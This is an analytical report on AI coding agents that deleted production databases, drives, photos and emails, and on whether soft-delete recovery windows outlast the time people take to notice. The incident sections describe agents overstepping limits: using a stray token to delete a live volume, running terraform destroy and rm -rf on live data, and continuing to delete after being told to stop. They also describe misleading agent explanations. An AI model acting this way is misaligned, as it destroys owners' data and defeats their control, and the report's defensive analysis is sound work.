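Several owners have described in detail how an AI agent deleted their live data and how they tried to get it back. Readers can judge how much a recovery window helped, or could have helped, from what the agent did, how soon a person noticed, whether a window existed and applied to the command, and what finally restored the data. Most of the evidence comes from the owners or from journalists who repeated their posts, so the times are often approximate.

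### PocketOS and its missing backups

PocketOS, the Railway customer whose production database an agent deleted in nine seconds, makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and it deleted the database on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jer Crane's claim that a single API call destroyed the database and all its volume-level backups. Some reports misdate the deletion, including The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, which puts it on 25 April, the day Crane wrote his post about it.

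The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

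When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That would explain why it deleted a volume holding live data, but the agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and within 10 minutes had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive and head of solutions on X. The dashboard's 48-hour recovery window would have left him more than 47 hours to undo the deletion, but the API had no such window at the time.

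Crane and Railway give different accounts of the backups. Crane reported them destroyed, and he had good reason to, since Railway's own documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He argued that a copy stored in the same place as the original shouldn't be called a backup. The newest backup he could still recover was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

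On 27 April, Crane said that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that a cascade deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's web interface, and that the customer now has all its data. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data centre failure, even for customers who have not set up backups. He does not say which copy Railway restored.

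Both accounts could be largely true, because Crane described what he could see and Railway described what it still held. But Railway's repair also delays the deletion of the backups themselves, so the old cascade had probably started to destroy them, not just hidden them from view.

The hidden copy was of no use to the customer until Railway's staff found it, about three days after the deletion. PocketOS had been running on the old backup since the weekend, so it presumably had to merge new bookings with the recovered ones. Crane's post had also spread widely by then, and it is unclear whether Railway would have made the same effort for a customer without an audience.

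Railway's API now has the same recovery window as the dashboard, so an owner who noticed such a deletion as quickly as Crane did could undo it without waiting for Railway's staff.

### The DataTalks.Club database

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, another hosting provider had restored a customer's data from a copy that the customer could not see. The customer, DataTalks.Club, runs online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the system behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the platform's operator, alexeyondata, gives an hour-by-hour account.

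The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has built, and its "destroy" command removes whatever the file lists. The operator had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without a record of the systems already running, Terraform began to build duplicates of them.

The operator stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent then replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent proposed running terraform destroy because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS's command-line tool. The operator found this logical and let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the live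 course platform, so Terraform removed the platform's load balancers (which spread traffic across servers), private network and database.

At about 11 p.m., soon after the command finished, the operator checked the course site and found it down. He looked for the backup that AWS made every night at 2 a.m. AWS's event log showed that the backup had been made, but it was gone from his console. The database ran on Amazon RDS, which by default deletes these backups along with the instance.

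At about midnight he upgraded to a support plan with a promised one-hour response, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Around 12.30 a.m., AWS staff told him they could see a snapshot on their side. Restoring it took a long phone call and the help of an internal AWS team. The database was back at about 10 p.m., roughly 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

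AWS probably used its support procedure for deleted RDS instances, though alexeyondata doesn't name it. While the operator waited, he had to consider that the data might be permanently lost. He was already planning how to manage the course then under way without it, but the data from older courses would have been lost.

The last nightly backup was about 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database. If AWS restored only that backup, homework submitted after it was made could have been missing, but alexeyondata mentions no such loss.

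He now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, because he had never fully tested restoring from a backup.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups saved only part of the data.

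### Deletions on personal computers

On a personal computer, there may be no provider with a hidden copy. Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, was using Google's coding tool Antigravity to build a program that would sort his photos. On 27 November 2025, the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files but ran "rmdir /s /q d:\" and emptied his D: drive, according to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026).

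The user had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He evidently noticed the deletion during the session, since he asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete the drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that he could not recover the deleted files but had copies of most of them on another drive.

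The files never reached the Windows Recycle Bin. In a message quoted by Fudzilla, the agent said the "/q" ("quiet") flag in its command had bypassed the bin. This is almost certainly wrong. According to Microsoft, the flag only stops Windows from asking for confirmation before it deletes a folder and everything inside it. Command-line deletions in Windows normally skip the Recycle Bin, so the files would have been just as hard to recover without the flag.

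A confirmation prompt might have made the agent stop, but in Turbo mode the agent might have been able to answer the prompt itself. A company that bans its agents from using the quiet flag would therefore still need a way to restore deleted files.

The same thing may have happened again in July 2026. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Antigravity ran a similar command on the main C: drive and deleted personal folders. The agent again reported that the files did not go to the Recycle Bin.

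Copies on the same disk can disappear along with the originals. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to test repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions into the real files, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, and 48,218 of them were live.

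The developer kept version history in Git, a program that records changes to code, but the agent deleted the stored contents of that history too. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The agent told the developer to stop and read its message about the damage. TechRadar doesn't report whether he got the files back, though other developers suggested recovery software and Windows' shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk.

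Sebastien Guillemot, another developer, was luckier. In August 2026 he asked Claude for a script that would clean up after other agents without deleting files still in use. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, the folder that holds a user's files. The script passed, but the test's clean-up step used the same variable name and deleted the directory, which held 700 gigabytes.

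Guillemot noticed the deletion but stopped it too late. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup. He rebuilt most of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

### Files that a provider could restore

A recovery window probably saved one family's photos. In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, according to AI Incident Database's *Claude Cowork Allegedly Deleted Folder Containing 15 Years of Family Photos*. The agent's script ran "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and its contents, on a folder the agent had assumed was empty. The folder held about 15 years of photos.

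The agent admitted the mistake in the same session. Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that Davidov couldn't find the photos in the computer's trash or in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Standard recovery tools also failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Davidov then called Apple's support line, learned of a restore feature in iCloud and got the photos back.

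Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* explains that people can recover files deleted from iCloud Drive within the last 30 days, even if they deleted them on another device, unless someone has permanently removed them. The agent's command skipped the computer's trash, but iCloud apparently treated the synchronised change as an ordinary deletion, so the files entered iCloud's recovery window, which the agent had not touched.

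Exactly how the photos were recovered remains a little uncertain. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* attributes the recovery to the 30-day window, while Landymore describes a return to an earlier backup point. Either way, Davidov nearly missed the option because he did not know the feature existed.

Online storage also saved the files of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the incident to 4 November 2026.

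According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross credits Dropbox's version history and says that Claude could not reach it. But Claude had offered to retry the restore itself through a browser, and if that browser was signed in to Dropbox, Claude could perhaps have reached the recoverable copies too.

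An owner should also check the recovery options before believing an automated message that the data is gone. In summer 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database. The Register reports that the customer was told Replit could not restore it, but a rollback to an earlier state recovered the data.

Another deletion should have been easy to reverse, but the outcome is unclear. In late February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in the Gmail account of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that she noticed and told it to stop, but it carried on. If the agent used Gmail's ordinary delete command, she would have had 30 days to restore the deleted emails from the trash.

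### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported the largest of these losses in working time, though an agent may not have caused it. The production company Mastiff was finishing a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* for the broadcaster TV4. The newspaper's anonymous sources claimed that Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server, which then deleted the edited season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes an estimate of several hundred days of lost work.

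TV4 confirmed the loss but disputed the cause. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, "not AI". The director's denial left open the possibility that a person had used an AI tool carelessly, but the later statement seems to rule that out. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't check either version.

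The damage is the same in both versions. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, Mastiff's backup system failed and only the raw footage survived. Editors have to recut the season from the beginning, and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to 2027. The reports don't establish when anyone noticed the deletion or whether the server had a recovery window.

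### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agent did | When a person noticed | Was there a recovery window, and did the command pass through it? | What brought the data back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a volume through Railway's API | Within 10 minutes | 48 hours on the dashboard, but none on the API | Railway, from a copy it has not identified |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran terraform destroy with the wrong state file | Soon after the command finished | No soft delete for the database | AWS staff, from a snapshot hidden from the customer |
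| Antigravity, November 2025 | Emptied a drive from the command line | During the session | The command skipped the Recycle Bin | Nothing for the deleted files, but the owner had copies of most |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Followed junctions into live files | When the agent reported it | None known to have covered the files | Unknown |
| Guillemot, August 2026 | Deleted a home directory during a test | While it was running | None known to have covered the files | Git, logs and other records, for most of it |
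| Davidov, February 2026 | Deleted a photo folder from the command line | When the agent reported it | Skipped the computer's trash, but probably entered iCloud's 30-day window | iCloud's restore feature |
| Baude, November 2026 | Deleted a syllabus and class notes | After lunch | Recoverable copies in Dropbox | Dropbox |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing for the edit, but the raw footage survived |

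Where the time is known, every owner noticed the deletion within about an hour. But publicised cases over-represent deletions that people noticed at once, so they are weak evidence that a 48-hour recovery window is long enough. An owner who watches a drive empty or reads an agent's apology knows what happened and can report it. If an agent deletes an old archive that nobody opens for six months, the owner may never connect the loss with the agent.

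A larger collection of public reports has the same bias. The security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 such reports from September 2023 to May 2026, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. It found 344 that concerned companies and established real damage in 137, including 65 cases of deleted data. Cyera sells products that protect data from such accidents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count shows that the cases above are far from the only ones, but not how many deletions remain undiscovered.

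Successful recoveries are probably under-reported too. Someone who restores a folder from the trash ten minutes after an agent deleted it has little reason to post about it, so recovery windows may work more often than the published cases suggest.

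## How long do people take to notice a mass deletion?

People can notice a mass deletion within minutes if it stops something they use, but they may take weeks or months if it removes data they rarely open. In nearly all the publicised agent incidents, people noticed quickly. Evidence on slower discoveries comes mostly from cases of human error and faulty programs before agents, and from investigations of break-ins. None of this evidence measures deletions by agents, so it can only suggest how long an agent's deletion might go unnoticed.

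The time to notice a mass deletion runs from the deletion until a person who can act learns of it. Two other delays also matter. The service may take minutes or hours to record the deletion, or may never record it. The person who learns of it also has to find out how much is missing, because someone who spots one missing folder may not realise that the agent deleted forty. These delays can overlap, and a customer may well complain before anything appears in a log.

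### Atlassian's deleted sites

Atlassian makes software for tracking work and sharing documents, including Jira and Confluence. Its review of an April 2022 outage (Atlassian, 2022) describes how engineers ran a script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. The team requesting the deletion had supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs, and the API accepted both without a warning. A first run on 30 sites had gone well because the team had collected those IDs before the mix-up. The next run, on 5 April, deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC.

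A customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running. If it deleted sites at a steady pace, about 300 were gone by then, and stopping it at once would have saved nearly 600. But Atlassian didn't confirm that the script had caused the problem until 08:53. Customers usually report a symptom, such as a site that won't load, and somebody still has to find the cause.

Atlassian's monitoring detected nothing, because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow. Software that looks for faults or intruders could easily also miss deletions by an agent that holds a valid token and sends ordinary commands.

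The deletion also made it harder for customers to report the problem. Atlassian's support form required a login and a valid site address, which most of the affected customers no longer had. The script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details, and Atlassian needed days to compile a reliable list. An agent that can delete a company's support system and customer records could similarly keep customers from reporting the loss.

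Atlassian had the script's list of sites, so it knew from the start which ones were gone. Even so, it first put the number of affected customers at about 400, partly because many of the sites were inactive, free or small. It did not give the incident its highest severity level until 12:38, five hours after the first deletion, once staff understood how hard the restoration would be. An agent that chooses its targets as it goes may leave no list of what it deleted.

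The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore a single site, but it had no way to restore hundreds at once into databases that other customers were still using. Its first method involved about 70 steps and took 48 hours per batch of sites, so the whole job would have taken three weeks. Engineers then found a way to reuse the old site IDs, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per site.

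Only by auditing data it had already returned to customers did Atlassian learn that staff had restored some databases to too early a point, which affected 57 customers. Atlassian then recovered the missing data and says that nobody lost more than five minutes of work.

Atlassian promised to introduce soft delete across all its systems. In a progress update that November, Atlassian (2022) said that fewer of its services could now carry out deletions and announced an upcoming control called "Site Delayed Deletion".

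### The missing songs at Google Music

Google took about a month to notice a much larger deletion. In early 2012, it redesigned the program that removed songs from Google Music after users deleted them. The new version first ran on 6 February and removed the songs' metadata. Nothing seemed wrong, so the team let a second stage remove the audio.

On 6 March, a user reported that Google Music was skipping songs that used to play. Staff first investigated it as a possible streaming fault. The next day, an engineer found that a song's entry no longer pointed to its audio, and he eventually traced this to the deletion program. By 8 March, Google had found that the program wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users.

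Google doesn't mention any earlier complaints from the other users. Someone with thousands of songs may not play a particular one for months, and may mistake a skipped song for a glitch.

There were too many files to check by hand, so the team wrote a program to estimate the damage. It took shortcuts to get an answer quickly, and Google warned that the true loss could be greater. Google then found that its backup tapes held only 436,223 of the songs, because the faulty program had deleted about 161,000 others before anyone backed them up. The songs on tape were available again on 13 March, after trucks had delivered more than 5,000 tapes. Google recovered most of the others from the music store, which still had copies. A small number were users' own uploads, which their computers had to send again, and this took more than a week.

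People can also overestimate a loss. Google gives the example of an email provider that told its users, after about 10 days of disruption, that their old messages were permanently lost. Several days later, it announced that it could recover them, but some angry users had already switched providers.

Google's wider experience suggests that slow discovery is fairly common. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion, which people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went into use. It also reports that most of its account hijackings and data integrity problems are discovered within 60 days.

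Google's 60-day figure implies that a typical problem surfaces in under 60 days, but it doesn't show how long the slowest ones take. A majority could mean 55% or 95%, and Google doesn't give the number of cases. The figure also includes hijacked accounts, whose owners may notice quickly because they can't log in, and it excludes problems that nobody ever found.

### Loud and quiet deletions

Atlassian's deletion was easy to notice because it stopped a service that people were using. A deletion is harder to notice when it removes data that nobody currently needs, such as an archive, a former employee's folder or the records of a finished project. Everything else keeps working, so nobody has a reason to check for missing data.

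How soon people notice a mass deletion depends more on when somebody next needs the data than on how much was deleted. If 200 people use a folder every day, one of them will probably report it missing within an hour of starting work. But suppose only one person uses a folder, once every three months, and an agent deletes it at a random time between visits. When that person next looks for the folder, it will have been missing for about six weeks on average, and for three months at worst.

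A mass deletion should be easier to notice than the loss of one folder, because it probably includes something that somebody uses often. But that person may report only the item they needed. If an agent deletes a whole shared drive, a colleague might ask for one missing spreadsheet, and an administrator might restore just that file. The administrator would then believe the problem was solved while the rest of the drive was still missing.

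Fast deletions are also generally easier to notice than slow ones. Google contrasts a program that cuts a database from a million rows to 10 in one minute with one that deletes 10 rows a minute for weeks. At the slower rate, deleting a million rows would take nearly 10 weeks. Google expects people to notice an emptied database quickly, but thinks it might take days for the right person to learn of a gradual loss. An agent that tidies a company's files every night could cause a gradual loss if it removed a few useful files each time.

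An agent can also make its own deletion easier or harder to notice. Several owners learned of a loss because the agent told them. But an agent can report a mistake only if it recognises one. If it deletes an archive because it mistakes the files for clutter, it will probably report a successful clean-up. If it deletes a database and then creates an empty one under the same name, the application may start without errors, and the owner might not discover the loss until a customer asks about an old order.

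### Figures from break-ins

Security companies regularly measure dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before someone detects the break-in. It is the closest widely published figure to the time people take to notice a mass deletion. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff.

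The report attributes the increase largely to these two groups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also points to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a secret access tool, stayed for an average of 393 days.

Dwell time is an imperfect stand-in for the time people take to notice missing data. It starts when the intruder gets in, which may be long before any data is deleted. An intruder might spend two weeks exploring a network and delete the backups on the last day, and the company might notice within an hour. Spies also work hard to stay hidden, while an agent that makes a mistake usually has no reason to hide it. Dwell time could therefore greatly exaggerate how long an obvious deletion goes unnoticed.

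For quiet deletions, Mandiant's figures could instead underestimate how long people take to notice. Companies pay for tools and staff to find intruders, but few people search for files that a trusted program deleted with permission. A company that detects an intruder may still not know which files are missing. The figures also cover only break-ins that somebody discovered and thought serious enough to investigate.

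Mandiant's figures on who notices first may be more useful. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, an outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Ransomware gangs announced themselves in 44% of their attacks, because they have to make contact to get a ransom. A company therefore can't assume it will be the first to know about a problem in its own systems. Atlassian and Google both first heard about their deletions from users.

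### What the logs record

A company can discover a quiet deletion before anyone needs the data if it watches its audit logs, which record who did what and when. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, entries in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, typically arrive about five minutes after an API call, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found AWS's figure accurate.

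Five minutes is fast enough for almost any purpose, but CloudTrail doesn't record every deletion by default. According to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, the default is to log management events, such as the deletion of a whole database server, but not data events, which are actions on the contents of a resource.

Deleting an object in S3 or an item in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services, is a data event. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers must choose each type of resource they want to log and pay extra to log it. If they limit the log to particular buckets, CloudTrail doesn't record data events in the others.

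Under the default settings, an agent that deletes an entire database leaves a record in CloudTrail, but one that deletes a million files from S3 one at a time may not. People would probably notice the missing database without a log, but they are much more likely to need one to discover that somebody has deleted old files.

A log can also expire before anyone consults it. AWS automatically keeps a 90-day history of management events that nobody can alter, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*. An owner who discovers a loss after four months would need to have set up a longer record beforehand. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days because, without them, a company that finds an intruder after a year can't tell how the break-in started.

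Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office programs and online services, has an audit log that is on by default for enterprise customers. *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes before an event in the main services, including Exchange, SharePoint and OneDrive, appears in search results, but does not guarantee it. Microsoft keeps most records for 180 days, or for a year under its more expensive E5 licences.

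An administrator investigating a missing folder has to search this log. The search covers only the last seven days by default, so someone in a hurry could easily miss a deletion from the previous month. An administrator, or an agent with the same rights, can also turn off the log with a single command. An agent might do this while trying to fix an unrelated problem, and the company might then have no record of what the agent deleted afterwards.

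### Alarms that a valid token can set off

A log entry helps people notice a mass deletion sooner only if someone reads it or a program raises an alarm. An agent normally works with a valid token, so an alarm for stolen passwords or logins from unusual places would probably not go off. An alarm based on the number of deletions can go off no matter who sends the commands.

AWS CloudTrail Insights compares an account's API use with its usual pattern and flags large differences. A sudden burst of deletions could trigger it even if they were made with a valid token. But Insights is off by default, and AWS describes it as covering only management events. That would exclude the deletion of individual S3 objects, although AWS may have extended the feature since then.

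Customers can also build their own alarms. CloudTrail passes the events it logs to EventBridge, an AWS service that can respond to a particular event by, for example, messaging the person on call. This works for S3 deletions only if the customer has turned on logging for them. The customer must also choose the right event, because the obvious one may come only after the permanent deletion, as with volumes in Amazon's Recycle Bin.

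Choosing an alarm threshold is harder. Google says engineers are often reluctant to set alarms on deletion rates because each user's rate naturally varies over time. It suggests adding up all users' deletions and raising an alarm only at an extreme rate, such as 10 times the 95th percentile (the rate the service stays below 95% of the time).

Suppose a company's people and programs delete fewer than 1,000 files an hour 95% of the time. The alarm would go off at 10,000 deletions an hour. It would catch an agent that deleted 55,550 files in two minutes, as Claude Code did in September 2026, but miss one that deleted an archive of 6,000 files, however valuable they were. With a threshold low enough to catch the archive's deletion, the alarm might also go off during every ordinary clean-up, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

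Google also runs programs called validators, which check whether stored data is complete and consistent. Gmail's validators find inconsistencies within 24 hours. Google Drive's validators compare folder listings with the files themselves and can repair some mismatches automatically. In 2013, they kept a problem from becoming an emergency, so the repair could wait until Monday.

However, Gmail's validators use a significant share of its computing power, and the largest is so big that Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. Google thinks most small engineering teams that work quickly don't have the resources to build and maintain such a system.

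Validators of this kind might not catch an agent's deletion, because deleting a file with the normal command also removes its listing, so the remaining data is still consistent. A simple file count would work better. A small company could count the files in its important folders every night and alert someone if any total fell by more than, say, 10%. This would find most large deletions within a day, even in folders that nobody opens, as long as the agent can't change the counting program or its records.

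An alert still has to reach someone who can act on it. If it arrives on Friday evening in a mailbox that nobody reads until Monday, the wait adds more than two days to the time to notice. A company can measure this delay by deleting a test folder with the agent's token, without warning the staff, and timing how long the right person takes to respond.

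## Do the windows last longer than the noticing takes?

Soft-deleted data survives if nobody purges it early and someone starts the undelete before the recovery window ends. The second condition is N + S ≤ W, where N is the time to notice the deletion, S is the time from noticing to starting the undelete, and W is the length of the window.

If the recovery window W is zero, nobody can notice a deletion quickly enough to reverse it. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer whose volume had been deleted through Railway's API asks for any copy from before 20:40 UTC on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. The API had no recovery window at the time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced one on 1 May.

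Owners can easily forget about S. Someone has to trace the fault to a deletion, learn that an undelete exists and find a person with permission to run it. After a mass deletion, the condition must also hold for the last item the owner restores. Atlassian had to restore its 883 sites from backups, and its first method would have taken three weeks. If the sites had been in a 14-day recovery window and staff had undeleted them at that pace, the service would have purged about a third of them before staff reached them.

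### If noticing is a matter of chance

Suppose the chance that somebody notices a deletion is the same each day, however long the data has been missing. The time to notice then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m days and the undelete starts as soon as somebody notices, the chance of missing a W-day window is e^(−W/m). With a mean of 10 days and a 14-day window, that is e^(−1.4), or about 25%.

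| Mean time to notice | 2-day window | 7-day window | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 51% | 10% | 1% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 10 days | 82% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 94% | 79% | 63% | 37% | 5% |

A window as long as the average time to notice a deletion still fails 37% of the time. Reducing the failure rate to 5% requires a window three times the average, and reducing it to 1% requires 4.6 times.

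Real delays probably have a longer tail than this, with a few far longer than the rest. Suppose nine deletions in ten are obvious and take a day to notice on average, while the tenth is hard to spot and takes 91 days on average. The overall average is still 10 days. Short windows now do better than in the table because most deletions are noticed quickly, and the owner misses a 2-day window only 22% of the time. But extending the window from 14 days to 30 reduces the risk of missing it only from 9% to 7%, because nearly all the remaining losses are deletions that are hard to spot. To reduce the risk to 1%, the owner would need a window of about 210 days, compared with 46 in the simpler model.

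No published figures show how the time taken to notice deletions by agents is distributed. The nearest evidence concerns how long software outages last. A talk published by IT Revolution draws on almost 10,000 incidents in the VOID, a public collection of incident reports, and describes a large cluster of short incidents followed by a long tail. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, suggests that part of the reason is that engineers know how to fix the simple failures quickly, but nobody has a good answer to the long ones. The time taken to notice deletions could easily follow the same pattern, with many noticed quickly and some only much later.

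The chance of a very long incident can differ greatly even when the average length is the same. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) compares two distributions of incident length, each with a mean of 15 minutes. The probability of a 100-minute incident is around 10^−47 under the thin-tailed distribution and around 10^−5 under the heavy-tailed one.

A company that has recorded how long it took to notice past deletions should therefore count how many times exceeded the recovery window, rather than average them. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič similarly concludes from simulations that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions about incidents.

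### Weekends and holidays

The time it takes to notice a deletion also depends on when it happens. If an agent deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday and the recovery window is 48 hours, the service purges the data at 18:00 on Sunday. Someone who discovers the deletion at 09:00 on Monday is 15 hours too late. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so this timing is realistic.

A 48-hour window is still better than the example makes it look. Suppose an office works from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, and staff notice any deletion as soon as they are at work. The window would then expire before staff noticed only for deletions made between 18:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Saturday. That is 15 of the week's 168 hours, or about 9% of deletions if the agent deletes at a steady rate all week.

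Shorter windows can run out even on an ordinary weeknight. NetApp, which makes storage systems for companies, keeps certain deleted volumes in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. The same office is empty for 15 hours every night. If the system purged volumes after exactly 12 hours, the staff would arrive too late to recover more than a third of deleted volumes.

Longer windows have the same problem with holidays when only one person would recognise the loss. Seven and 14 days are both common defaults, but an employee who leaves at 18:00 on Friday for a week's holiday returns after nine days and 15 hours, too late for a 7-day window. After a two-week holiday, the employee returns after 16 days and 15 hours, too late for a 14-day window.

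### Deletions that go on for weeks

When an agent deletes files gradually, each file's recovery window starts when that file is deleted. In the sample output in AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*, for example, a volume enters the bin at 13:00 on 1 December and leaves it at 13:00 on 8 December, whatever happens to other volumes.

Suppose the agent deletes at a steady rate for T days until someone notices, stops it and starts the undelete. Everything it deleted in the last W days is still recoverable, and everything older is gone. If T is longer than W, the share lost is (T − W)/T. For an agent that has been at work for 60 days, that gives:

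- 97% lost with a 2-day window
- 88% with a 7-day window
- 77% with a 14-day window
- 50% with a 30-day window
- nothing with a 90-day window.

A gradual deletion therefore usually leaves some files recoverable and others permanently lost. The owner may find the most recently deleted files in the trash and assume that the rest are there too.

The purges also continue while the owner investigates, even after the agent has stopped. In the 60-day case with a 14-day window, another sixtieth of the original total is purged each day. The owner should stop the agent, then undelete the items closest to expiry. Starting with the newest deletions, which are often at the top of the list, would use up the time the oldest ones have left.

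### Comparing windows with known delays

The table compares some common windows with the delays in known cases. "Marginal" means the window and the delay are so close that a slow response could decide the outcome.

| Time to notice | 48 hours (Railway) | 7 days (Google Cloud Storage) | 14 days (Azure Backup) | 30 days (iCloud Drive) | 90 days (Azure Key Vault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 minutes (PocketOS, Atlassian) | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
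| 63 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 14 days (median break-in, Mandiant) | Fails | Fails | Marginal | Safe | Safe |
| 29 days (Google Music) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Marginal | Safe |
| 3 months (worst case for a folder opened once a quarter) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Marginal |
| 122 days (median espionage case, Mandiant) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

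Every recovery window in the table is long enough for deletions that people notice quickly. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion so soon that even NetApp's 12-hour queue would have been long enough, if it had applied to the command.

Google Music shows how much S can matter. A user reported the problem 29 days after the faulty program first ran, when a 30-day window would have had one day left. But Google did not have the list of missing songs, and could not request its backup tapes, until 8 March, day 31. By then, a 30-day window would have expired for whatever the first run deleted.

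The rows based on break-ins are a rough guide at best. They give medians, so half of the cases took longer, and a window marked "safe" could still be too short for some of them. Mandiant saw slightly fewer discoveries within a week in 2025 than in 2024, and more that took between a week and six months. If deletions followed the same pattern, a 7-day window would be becoming less useful. Microsoft recommends extending Azure Backup's 14-day window for threats that take time to identify, and the 180-day maximum would cover the median espionage case.

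### Why quietness matters more than speed

The time an agent spends deleting makes little difference to any of these results. With a mean time to notice of 10 days, a 14-day window fails 24.7% of the time if the deletion is instantaneous. If the deletion takes nine hours and nobody can notice it until the agent has finished, the first item deleted has already lost nine hours of its window, and the failure rate for that item rises to 25.6%. For a nine-second deletion, like the one at PocketOS, the change is negligible.

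How long a deletion goes unnoticed affects the risk far more than how fast the agent deletes. With the same 14-day window, the chance that the window closes before anyone notices is 1% if people take three days to notice on average and 63% if they take 30. Companies may therefore have more reason to worry about slow detection than fast deletion, at least where a recovery window exists and the agent can't purge.

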